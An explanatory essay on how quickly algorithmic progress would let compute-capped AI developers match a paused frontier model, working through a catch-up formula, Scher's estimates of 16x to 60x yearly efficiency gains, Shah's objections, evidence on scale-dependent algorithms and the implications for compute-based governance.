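# How quickly algorithmic progress lets compute-capped AI developers approach a paused frontier

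## The question and the arithmetic behind it

Developers of large AI models need less compute each year to train a model of a given ability, because they find better training methods, prepare better data, and improve post-training. People in the field call this algorithmic progress, although much of it concerns data. It eventually lets a developer with little compute train a model as good as one that a rival with much more compute built some years earlier.

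Normally, by the time a developer matches a rival's best model, the rival has built a stronger one. Suppose instead that the leading developers stop training stronger models, by agreement or under a law. Their best model, the paused frontier, then stays the same for the length of the pause. Other developers continue under a compute cap, a fixed upper limit on the computation used to train any one model. They can't use bigger training runs, so they can gain ground only by doing more with the same amount of computation. How long would it take one of them to match the paused frontier?

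### Why the question came up in 2026

Calls for a pause date back at least to a 2023 open letter that asked for six months. The idea gained an influential supporter on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading developer Anthropic, called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that developers spent the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

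None of them asked for a full stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". The interruptions so far have lasted weeks. OpenAI paused training on its model GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks. Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next flagship by at least six weeks but continued its smaller-scale research, as UA.News reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Others do want a real pause. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals, Lifland (2026) would halt AI research and development as soon as possible and expects that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. A completely paused frontier is therefore a limiting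 case. It is still useful because, other things equal, catching up takes longer if the frontier is still advancing slowly.

The speed at which followers catch up limits how long leading developers can pause without being overtaken. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party, or those projects will pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the current lead over Chinese developers at six to seven months.

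That figure describes rivals who are short of chips but free to use the ones they have. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. A strict cap could create a much larger gap, in the hundreds to one, in the size of single training runs. The hope is that a gap that large would delay rivals by years.

### Training compute and the efficiency that stretches it

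A model is, mechanically, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training runs text through the model in small pieces called tokens, compares the model's predictions with the actual text, and nudges the parameters to do better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, abbreviated FLOP, and a common rule of thumb gives it as:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

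The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token of training text. Passing a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Many current models send each token through only a small part of the network, so the count includes only active parameters, meaning those the model uses for a given token. A model with 10 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text takes about 10^24 FLOP to train, as does one with 20 billion active parameters and half the text. A compute cap fixes the product of active parameters and training tokens, but the developer can choose a larger model with less text or a smaller one with more.

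The rule is most accurate for the first long pass over text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts at a task and learns from the graded results, adds operations that the rule doesn't cover, so whoever sets a cap has to decide whether to count them. They also have to decide whether to count the compute that developers use for experiments before the final run.

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public records of how developers train their models, explains compute efficiency with a graph in a newsletter essay on software progress. The graph has training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical one. With a given set of methods, capability rises with compute along a line. A better method shifts the line to the left, and the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for a given capability is the compute-efficiency gain. If cleaner data lets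 a developer reach with 10^24 FLOP what used to take 3 × 10^24, the gain is 3. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain since some reference date, so the new run counts as 3 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of efficiency gains: an access effect, which makes a given level of performance cheaper to reach, and a performance effect, which increases the performance a given budget can buy. They adapted these from Tucker and colleagues (2020), whose *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* made the corresponding argument about training data. In the basic model of Pilz and colleagues, everyone gets the same improvements, so small developers reach the previous frontier while large ones advance further and stay ahead indefinitely. Under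 a pause, the leaders no longer benefit from the performance effect, but everyone else still does.

Pilz and colleagues, however, measure efficiency in dollars, which combines gains from better algorithms and cheaper chips. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They report that computation per dollar doubled about every two years and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for this task about every nine months. Over four years, those trends give roughly a 4-fold gain from hardware and a 40-fold gain from algorithms, which together come close to the 200-fold fall in price. Under a cap set in FLOP, a follower still gets the full benefit of the algorithmic gain, but the hardware gain only makes the permitted run cheaper.

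### Catching up and moving ahead

"Algorithmic progress" also refers to two quantities that can differ a lot, and arguments about how fast followers advance fail when people confuse the two.

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a capability that some model has already reached. Anyone with decent records can measure it by comparing the compute used to train the first model at a given capability level with that of later models that reached the same level with less.

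Progress at the frontier is the yearly gain from better algorithms in reaching capabilities that no model has yet reached. It is much harder to observe because it depends on a comparison with a model that nobody built. The Epoch AI essay uses GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as an example. To separate the effect of newer methods from that of larger runs, it would help to know how good a GPT-4 ten times the size would have been with the techniques of its day, but public data on released models can't show this.

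There are good reasons to expect catching up to be quicker. A follower knows the target is reachable. It can use methods that the leader published or accidentally revealed, and it can train on the leader's outputs (distillation). As the essay points out, the concept of effective compute fits distillation poorly. A developer whose largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP can distil that model into one of similar ability that needs less compute, but distillation doesn't let it exceed that ability with another 10^25 FLOP. ChinaTalk compares followers to cyclists who draft behind another rider and so spend less energy to hold the same speed. It estimates that without this advantage Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the present gap.

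When the frontier is paused, the catch-up rate is the one that matters until a follower draws level. After that, the follower is at the frontier too and has no leader to learn from. However, every measured catch-up rate comes from years in which the leaders kept releasing better models. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an American slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If they are right, past catch-up rates overstate the rate during a pause.

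### A formula for the delay

Let F be the training compute of the paused frontier model, C the cap, and g the factor by which efficiency improves each year. A follower that trains at the cap has effective compute C at the start, C × g after one year and C × g^t after t years. For a sense of the compounding, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, work out that at 3× a year a training run that needed 10,000 H100 chips (a widely used Nvidia model) in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. The follower draws level when C × g^t equals F. Solving for the time gives:

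T = ln(F/C) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

The worked example uses F = 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a strict cap of C = 10^24 FLOP, which gives a 500-fold gap. The value of F is Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4 model, the largest estimate it had published as of September 2025, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). The table shows how long the gap takes to close at four yearly rates, all within the span of published estimates, and how a wider gap changes the result. The durations are calculated here from the formula and do not appear in any of the works named above.

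| Yearly efficiency factor (g) | 500-fold gap | 1,500-fold gap | 5,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 years | 6.7 years | 7.8 years |
| 10× | 2.7 years | 3.2 years | 3.7 years |
| 20× | 2.1 years | 2.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 60× | 1.5 years | 1.8 years | 2.1 years |

The wait depends mostly on the rate of algorithmic progress. For a 500-fold gap, raising the rate from 3× to 10× a year shortens the wait by three years, while a similar proportional increase from 20× to 60× shortens it by only about seven months. Below 3×, the wait grows quickly, to nine years at 2× and more than fifteen at 1.5×. For anyone planning a pause, whether the true rate is 2× or 10× therefore matters much more than whether it is 20× or 60×.

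The catch-up time grows with the logarithm of the gap, so making the frontier model ten times larger, or the cap ten times tighter, adds only about two years if algorithms improve 3× a year and exactly one year if they improve 10× a year.

So far the formula has treated followers as if they began with the methods that produced the frontier model. Leading developers keep many of their methods and much of their data private, and Pilz and colleagues name proprietary algorithmic advances as one way in which leaders widen their advantage. A second factor, s, covers this. It is the number of times more compute the followers would need at the start of the pause, with what they know then, to reproduce the frontier model:

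T = ln(sF/C) / ln(g)

With s = 3, the 500-fold gap becomes 1,500-fold, as in the table's third column. This adds a year to the followers' wait if algorithmic progress is 3× a year, and about six months if it is 10× a year. The factor s can also be below 1. If the frontier model was already a year old when the pause began, the followers may by then have had better methods than its makers used, and so have already made part of the progress they needed to catch up.

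The formula also applies without a pause. If the leaders kept training at F and shared every improvement, a follower at the cap would always match the model they had T years earlier. If the leaders paused, the follower would match their last model after T years.

### What the formula takes for granted

Hardly anyone would quarrel with the algebra. The disagreement is over what has to be true for it to apply.

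This arithmetic assumes a constant rate of progress, but the rate could fall. Suppose efficiency improves 10× in the first year of the pause, and each later year adds half as many powers of ten as the year before, which gives about 3.2× in the second year and 1.8× in the third. The total gain would then never exceed 100×. A follower starting at 10^24 FLOP would approach 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, a fifth of what it needs to match the frontier, and would never catch up. At a steady 10× per year, it would catch up in 2.7 years. The first year is the same in both cases, so a high initial rate is weak evidence that a gap of this size will close. The rate could also rise. Scher and Thiergart note that algorithmic progress is mostly intellectual work, which AI may automate relatively early, and Amodei claims in his September essay that AI's growing ability to build its successors has already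 made progress drastically faster since the summer.

The slowing example includes a ceiling on algorithmic progress, but the formula has none, so it implies that enough progress would eventually reproduce the frontier model's abilities under any compute cap. That can't be true for every cap, because a small enough model can't store the knowledge a large one holds. It is not known whether the smallest cap that would still allow this is near 10^24 FLOP or far below it.

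Another problem is that g is a single factor applied to training runs of every size. Pilz and colleagues assume only that a given amount of compute yields more performance over time. If some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning they save more compute in large runs than in small ones, then a rate measured while runs were growing will overstate progress for a developer stuck at the cap. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's summary of its findings. Sceptics of fast catch-up rely heavily on this scale-dependence. If the overall rate is 10× but a capped developer gets only 3×, the wait in the example rises from 2.7 years to 5.7.

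F is also less certain than a figure like 5 × 10^26 suggests. The Grok 4 estimate rests on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. The evidence for other developers can be even weaker. In its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI marks the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as speculative, and it derives a ninefold range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26, from remarks about what the model cost. It inferred the compute behind Claude 3 Opus from the model's benchmark scores, so that number can't be used to test how compute relates to scores. Today's best models may well have used more compute than Grok 4, as the 5,000-fold column allows. Errors of this size move the answer by a year or two at 3× and by a year or less at 10×. These are substantial errors, but the uncertainty about g matters more.

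The hardest assumption to repair is that capability runs along one scale. The formula gives a single date on which the follower matches the frontier, but a real follower could match it early on mathematics, later on software work and much later on obscure facts, so each ability would have its own T. "Frontier-equivalent" therefore means little without a named measure. The choice of measure can even produce a match by itself. Pilz and colleagues observe that many tasks have a performance ceiling, and that laggards catch up as leaders approach it. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left little room for improvement. A follower that ties with the frontier model on a test near its ceiling may still be far behind on harder work.

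Composite scores reduce this problem but don't remove it. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number per model, and in November 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that when the institute's staff gave those two and four other models real tasks from their own jobs, none met the standard it sets for its employees. A capped developer's model could match the paused model's score on the index but might still be worse at that kind of work.

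## The view that compute requirements fall tenfold or more each year

The usual figure for algorithmic progress used to be about 3× a year. It came from work by Ho and colleagues on models released between 2012 and 2023, and covered only pre-training, the first long pass over text. Scher and Thiergart relied on it when they wrote about verifying international agreements. In December 2025, Scher concluded that it was much too low for developers who are catching up.

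Scher's analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, is the most direct case for fast catch-up. It estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing model fell by roughly 16× to 60× a year between 2023 and 2025. Scher described the work as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. At those rates, a follower would close the 500-fold gap in the worked example in about 1.5 to 2.2 years, compared with 5.7 years at 3×. These durations come from the formula and are not Scher's own estimates of how long a pause could last.

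### From a benchmark score to a yearly rate

Scher took estimates of training compute from Epoch AI's public database. To measure capability, he used the Intelligence Index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. At the time, the index averaged a model's scores on ten widely used benchmarks. He corrected a few compute estimates that he believed were wrong, and for his main result he kept only models whose estimates Epoch AI rates as "confident" or "likely".

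He then picked a capability level, such as a score of at least 30, and listed the models that reached it in order of release. He kept the first model and each later one that used less training compute than every model before it on the list. Of the 31 models in his data that scored 30 or more, he kept five, the first released in December 2024 and the last in September 2025.

Next he fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute against release date. The slope is the number of powers of ten by which the compute requirement falls in a year. At a score of 30 the slope is 1.22, so the compute needed for that score fell about 17× a year (10^1.22 ≈ 17).

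Scher did this for every fifth point from 5 to 60. Two models with usable compute estimates had reached 65, but only one set a record, which isn't enough to fit a line. The table gives his results and the weight he assigned to each level.

| Score of at least | Yearly fall in training compute | Models setting a record low | Period | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16× | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 5 |
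| 10 | 70× | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 5 |
| 15 | 11× | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 8 |
| 20 | 9× | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 9 |
| 25 | 210× | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 9 |
| 30 | 17× | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 8 |
| 35 | 26× | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 8 |
| 40 | 16× | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 8 |
| 45 | 30,000× | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 8 |
| 50 | 2× | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 0 |
| 55 | 11× | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 0 |
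| 60 | 6× | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 0 |

He set the weights by judgement, giving more to levels where many models had set records and none to the three highest levels, which had two models each. The weighted mean of the slopes is 1.76 powers of ten a year, or 57×, which he rounds to 60×. At that rate the compute requirement halves every two months. The unweighted median of the twelve slopes is 1.21 powers of ten a year, or 16×, at which the requirement halves in just under three months.

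He averaged the slopes rather than the factors, which matters because a simple average of the factors in the table would be about 2,500× a year, nearly all of it from the single entry of 30,000×.

### How much the spread undermines the result

The estimates range from 2× to 30,000× a year, but both extremes come from very short periods. The 2× figure rests on two models released five weeks apart. The 30,000× figure comes from a line that fell roughly 300-fold in under seven months, which gives an absurd number when extrapolated to a full year. That line starts with xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, on Epoch AI's estimates, and Scher accepts that nobody made a tenfold algorithmic advance in that week.

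The level at 45 still has a large effect on the headline figure of 60×. His table implies that removing it would lower the weighted mean from 57× to about 25×, while the median would hardly change. The median of 16× is therefore a better single number to take from this analysis than the 60×.

The longest lines, for scores of 5, 15 and 20, each cover more than two years and show some of the slowest declines, at 16×, 11× and 9× a year. All three start with GPT-4. Weaker models had probably reached the lowest scores earlier and with less compute, but they lack either a compute estimate or a score, so the line for a score of 5 is probably too steep. These longer records still seem to support a rate of around 10× better than anything near 60×.

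Scher tested how much the result depends on single models. He removed one record-setting model at a time, recalculated which of the rest set records, and refitted the line. At eight of the nine levels that count towards his weighted mean, no single removal brought the rate below about 8× a year. The exception was a score of 10, where the line has only three models and the rate ran from 1.15× to ten million × a year depending on which one he dropped. Removing a model could also raise the rate sharply, from 16× to almost 17,000× a year at a score of 40. The test is good evidence that the rate on this index was well above 3× a year, but it gives little support to any particular figure.

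Removing models one at a time also doesn't correct the main bias in the method, which Scher points out himself. The method uses the lowest compute at each level, so an estimate that is too low can set the trend, while one that is too high is usually excluded. An early version of his analysis gave rates such as 200× because Epoch AI's database had wrong figures for a couple of models. He found and fixed those by hand, but he can't have caught every smaller error of the same kind.

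Using stricter or looser criteria for which data to include changed the weighted mean less than one might expect. With only the "confident" compute estimates, the weighted mean was 47× and the median was 13×. With every model that had any compute estimate, the mean was 55×, but the median rose to 70×. Starting in July 2024 gave a mean of about 71× and a median of about 17×. That start date removes many older models whose index scores Artificial Analysis had only estimated.

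Others have used the same approach but trusted it less. An appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports estimates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median near 10×, but calls the method quite unreliable because data are scarce. Scher found that reason unconvincing because the paper's preferred method relies on only twelve models from three generations of Meta's Llama. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which puts the rate at about 10×, calls the 30,000× result a dubious outlier.

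After taking other evidence into account, Scher expected about 20× for the following year rather than 60×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. He went lower partly because of the price of using models. Adjusted for how many tokens each model needs to finish the same tests, prices have fallen more slowly than his training figures would suggest, although the two aren't directly comparable. Closing the 500-fold gap would take about 14 months at 200× and nine years at 2×.

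### Counting distilled models

The 3× estimate and Scher's differ partly because they measure different things. His figures cover a later period and include gains from post-training, which the older estimate deliberately excluded. Developers have added many techniques since 2023. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment written largely with Anthropic's Claude, lists about fifteen used in DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, three Chinese open-weight models. One of them splits the network into hundreds of small "experts" and sends each token through only eight. Another, a procedure called Muon for adjusting parameters during training, saves about 2× by itself, according to the comment. A list like this makes a higher rate more believable, but it doesn't establish one, because savings from separate techniques may not multiply.

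Scher also counts distilled models, which learned from stronger ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes them from its main analysis because the compute of the final training run doesn't explain what such a model can do, since much of the relevant compute went into the stronger model. Scher considers this exclusion unprincipled when the question is how fast others catch up. Followers will by default use existing models to write training data, supply word-by-word probabilities for smaller models to copy, and do some of the research and engineering. Developers also rarely disclose whether they distilled a model, so analysts can't reliably exclude distilled models.

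Scher's argument is stronger for a cap on the size of a follower's own training runs. The follower doesn't have to repeat the run that produced the teacher model, and the cap wouldn't count that run. But his rate then includes the effect of whatever access followers had to stronger models in 2023–2025. He notes that access varies, and mentions reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

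Distillation and the knowledge that someone else has already succeeded are also why he expects catch-up to be faster than progress at the frontier. On the other side, he notes that if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, leaders would need vast budgets to advance without better algorithms, so each algorithmic improvement would be worth a great deal to them. Returns diminish steeply for text prediction, but he is unsure how strongly they diminish on practical tasks.

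### Shah's objections and what survived them

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thought a few unusual models explained the high numbers. He named Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which many people believe used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If the first model to reach a score was wasteful, the next competent developer will appear to have made a huge advance. Shah wanted separate estimates for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, because a combined estimate would describe neither case accurately. The paused frontier would quite likely belong to a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, so if Shah is right, followers would gain on it more slowly than the high numbers imply.

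Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The weighted mean fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. He also cited his earlier test, in which Llama 3.1 405B wasn't the most influential model even on the line it starts, and the steepest line still fell by 3.5 powers of ten a year without Grok 3. The lines for scores of 30, 35 and 40, which include neither model, gave 16× to 26×.

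Shah then withdrew the claim that the two models drove the results, after looking at the graphs again and noticing that the Llama line also depended heavily on a model at its other end, EXAONE 4.0, which has only 1.2 billion parameters. He still thought the weighted mean fell a lot for the removal of two data points, and he suspected that Grok 3 alone accounted for the drop, so he preferred the median.

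Leaving out the two models doesn't fully answer his request for separate rates, because developers such as OpenAI publish too little about their compute. Scher gave the example of OpenAI's o1, which would have been the first model in Grok 3's range and plausibly used less compute. Including it would have made the line for that range less steep, but he had no good estimate for it. Shah would normally expect missing models to make the measured rate too low, so it's hard to know which way they bias the overall estimate.

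His other objections concerned what the index measures. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and benchmark questions leak into training data over time. Both raise the scores of later models without a matching rise in ability. Scher accepted these as important limitations and had already listed a related one. The index gives a lot of weight to recent benchmarks and to tasks in which a model uses tools, and hardly anyone was training models for those in 2023. A later model with little compute can therefore beat an older one partly because its developer trained it for the kinds of tasks the index emphasizes.

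They disagreed more about reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Scher scored each model at its highest reasoning setting. Shah objected that this moves part of the cost from training to use, so training compute is no longer a fair measure of what people pay for a given level of performance. Scher first responded that reasoning is simply a better method, as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) was when it replaced older designs. But he granted that the comparison may be improper where inference compute stands in for training compute. When he compared two Qwen models, the newer one needed about seven times as many output tokens to complete the index.

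Scher doubts that this matters much for catastrophic risk, because inference is cheap compared with the budgets of many dangerous groups. He cites a paper in which language models developed working software exploits for about $24 each. Shah answered that today's models are still far from catastrophically risky, and that the cost of running them does matter on the hardest tasks for which they are currently worth paying. If a rule caps only training compute, a follower can legally match the paused model by spending more on inference, so Scher's count is the relevant one for estimating when the match occurs. Shah's point about cost applies to how widely the model is then used, because the follower may not be able to afford to run its model as widely as the leader runs its own, especially if it is short of chips.

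By the end of the exchange, Shah agreed that 3× a year is too low for catch-up. He called 16× to 26× reasonable, or perhaps slightly high, for how fast the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score falls, but he expected real catch-up to be slower. Their written forecasts for September 2026 were close, and they disagreed more about how much to trust the method than about the rate. Shah still considered the method unreliable because its results vary widely and change with choices that shouldn't matter much. Scher agreed that nobody should be confident in a particular number, but noted that even the lower results were mostly above the 3× he had previously believed.

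### What governance writers infer

Rates like these worry people who want to regulate AI through training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls algorithmic progress the most widely discussed structural threat to that approach. It also lists distillation and the reuse of existing models as ways for developers to stay below a compute threshold. Scher's figures already include distillation, so a regulator who used them and added a separate allowance for distillation would count the same gain twice.

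Barnett (2026), who also works at MIRI, takes the argument furthest in *The Closing Window*. He examines which developments could leave governments unable to restrain AI if they later decide to. He has in mind a system that bans training runs above a set size, gathers AI chips into monitored data centres, and restricts research that would weaken the ban. He cites a range of 3× to 60× a year for how fast compute requirements fall. The top of that range is his colleague Scher's estimate, so the paper doesn't independently support it.

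Barnett argues that governments have to lower the compute threshold once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than it allows. As the requirement falls further, people could train such a model on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were enough, he writes, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. Scher and Thiergart had already concluded from the 3× figure that monitoring must expand over time or cover a lot of compute from the start. The higher rates make this much harder. In their example, two years of progress at 3× a year cut the chips needed for a training run from 10,000 to about 1,000. At 20× a year, the same run would need about 25 chips after two years.

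Lower thresholds also make enforcement harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares ways of verifying and enforcing international agreements, finds that detecting hidden chips is the task most likely to fail as the threshold comes down. It calls for work on how much banning some kinds of research could slow the threshold's fall.

Barnett thinks some such restrictions would probably be necessary to restrain AI progress "for more than a few months". How long progress could be restrained without them depends on the rate of algorithmic progress and on the margin between the compute threshold and the compute needed for a dangerous model. If the threshold started at a tenth of that compute, algorithmic progress would use up the margin in about two years at 3× a year, nine months at 20× and just under seven months at 60×. These figures are again arithmetic, and Barnett doesn't specify a margin.

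Scher's plan assumes that the models existing when it begins aren't catastrophically dangerous, and it would let people keep using them. A follower would therefore have to go beyond the paused frontier to build a dangerous model. Scher measured how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls when that model is available to learn from. His rates bear directly on how soon followers would reach the paused frontier, but they could overstate how fast followers would move past it.

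Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, which is plausible, since nobody can make researchers forget a published method. He rates a failure of research restrictions as merely difficult to reverse. Enforcing the restrictions might involve tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. Fairly few people can still advance the frontier, so a government would find it hard to recruit many of them into a secret programme unnoticed. These restrictions would achieve far less if AI systems learned to do the research themselves.

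## The view that gains at a fixed compute budget are much smaller

GPT-2 came out in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. If compute requirements had fallen tenfold a year over that time, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Epoch AI finds that hard to believe because the two models' algorithms don't look different enough, even though its own best guess is about 10× a year.

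One explanation, scale-dependence, is that developers made a few very good discoveries that help larger models more, and then trained ever larger models. On this view, even the old figure of 3× a year is too high for a developer with capped compute, and Scher's rates are far too high.

### Small models with old and new methods

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to break down the older estimate, which implies a total gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with older and newer methods, rather than comparing released models, and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text).

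The experiments started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one part at a time with an older version. Most parts made little difference. A newer formula for the neurons' output reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and newer schedules for the size of the training steps saved less than 5%. The largest reductions, by a factor of about 1.9 each, came from a better procedure for adjusting the parameters and from moving the step that rescales the numbers inside each layer.

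Gundlach and colleagues then put four old parts back at once, producing a model close to the 2017 Transformer. If the separate savings multiplied, this model should have needed 3.43× as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33× as much. They compare the single replacements to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. The savings from the fifteen DeepSeek and Kimi techniques may overlap in the same way.

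They also compared the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and stores information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory, whereas a Transformer can access every earlier token directly. They trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 11 million on ordinary web text. The Transformer was 6.3× as efficient as the LSTM at about 10^15 FLOP and 26× as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The old and new Transformers, by contrast, improved at almost the same rate as each other when made larger.

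In each family the loss followed a power law:

loss − 1.9 ≈ A × C^(−a)

Here C is training compute, A is a constant for each design, and 1.9 is the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. At equal loss, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's grows as the Transformer's compute to the power of 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, since each tenfold increase in its compute multiplies that ratio by about 2.4.

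The only other one they identified concerns how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any increase in compute into a larger model. In 2022 a group at DeepMind corrected this with a model called Chinchilla, and recommended increasing model size and training text in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the older advice wastes by assuming the Chinchilla formula for loss is correct, rather than by training models. They put the waste at nearly 10× at 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

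### What remains once runs stop growing

They then extended these curves to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, their estimate of the 2025 compute frontier, where the total gain over the LSTM is 21,400×. The move to the Transformer accounts for 846× and the new balance between model size and training text for nearly 10×, or about 8,500× together. Everything else contributes only about 2.5×. Because gains multiply, their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale, where these two innovations make up 91% of the total. For 2012 to 2023, the period of the older estimate, the total is 6,930×, of which 2,700× (89%) depends on scale. The remaining 2.6× is mostly a 2× allowance for splitting the network into experts, a figure they took from other people's work.

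A gain of 2.6× over eleven years is about 9% a year. At that rate, a follower would need more than seventy years to close the 500-fold gap in the worked example. Nobody offers this as a forecast. It assumes no further discovery like the Transformer and excludes most of the gains from better data and post-training.

The same work shows how the measured rate of progress can be high even when no one discovers new algorithms. Suppose a developer trains a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each larger than the last, increasing compute as fast as the frontier has and changing nothing else. Its efficiency gain over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, while its gain over Transformers without experts stays at 2×.

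A capped developer keeps the gain that the Transformer provides at the compute cap. At 10^24 FLOP, this gain should be somewhat more than the 846× that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated for a smaller run. The developer can't get the additional gain that would come with a larger run, so it can narrow the gap with the paused frontier only by using methods or data that are new to it or that the frontier model's makers lacked.

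*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, considers a developer whose training runs stayed at 10^18 FLOP over the same period. The efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 is then 155× instead of 21,400×, and efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every seven. That is 1.9× a year instead of 3.5×, which would lengthen the wait in the worked example from five years to ten. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs would be more effective than the 3× figure suggests. There would be correspondingly less need to ban or monitor research, which Barnett thought was probably necessary.

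That comparison depends heavily on the choice of 10^18 FLOP, and Forethought notes that a different compute level would give a different doubling time. One proposed international agreement would set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, a million times higher. At a fixed 2 × 10^23 FLOP, switching from the LSTM to today's methods would have brought the full 21,400× gain, because that figure was calculated for runs of that size. So a new discovery can still be valuable to a developer with a high cap, even if the gain depends on scale. The developer gets the gain once, on adopting the discovery, and then has to wait for the next one. A smooth yearly rate describes this poorly, because the wait would depend on whether anyone makes a major discovery during the pause.

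Splitting a network into experts may be an example of this. Forethought cites two papers, one that puts the method's advantage at 7× at 10^22 FLOP and another that puts it at 20× at 10^20 FLOP. Both found that the advantage grows with compute. The estimates differ widely, but either would make the 2× allowance too low. However, followers such as DeepSeek already use the method, so they already have most of that gain.

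### Thirty per cent a year, and the case of nanochat

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, extends the argument past 2023. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, beyond the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have produced a gain of less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. He allows up to 3× for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5× for five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues had examined, and, as a guess, another 2× for newer techniques that they hadn't. He raised the total from 3–5× after readers objected. His estimate relies partly on Gundlach and colleagues' results, so it isn't independent support for them.

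Byrnes counts several other kinds of progress separately, including work that makes training run faster on particular chips. He thinks this work has a ceiling, since nobody can use more than 100% of a chip, and that much of it only keeps larger clusters as busy as smaller ones used to be. According to a reader's comment on the essay, large training runs achieved 30% of their chips' peak speed in 2019, 46% in 2022 and between 38% and 55% in 2024. Like cheaper hardware, these speedups don't raise the capability a follower can reach under a cap counted in FLOP.

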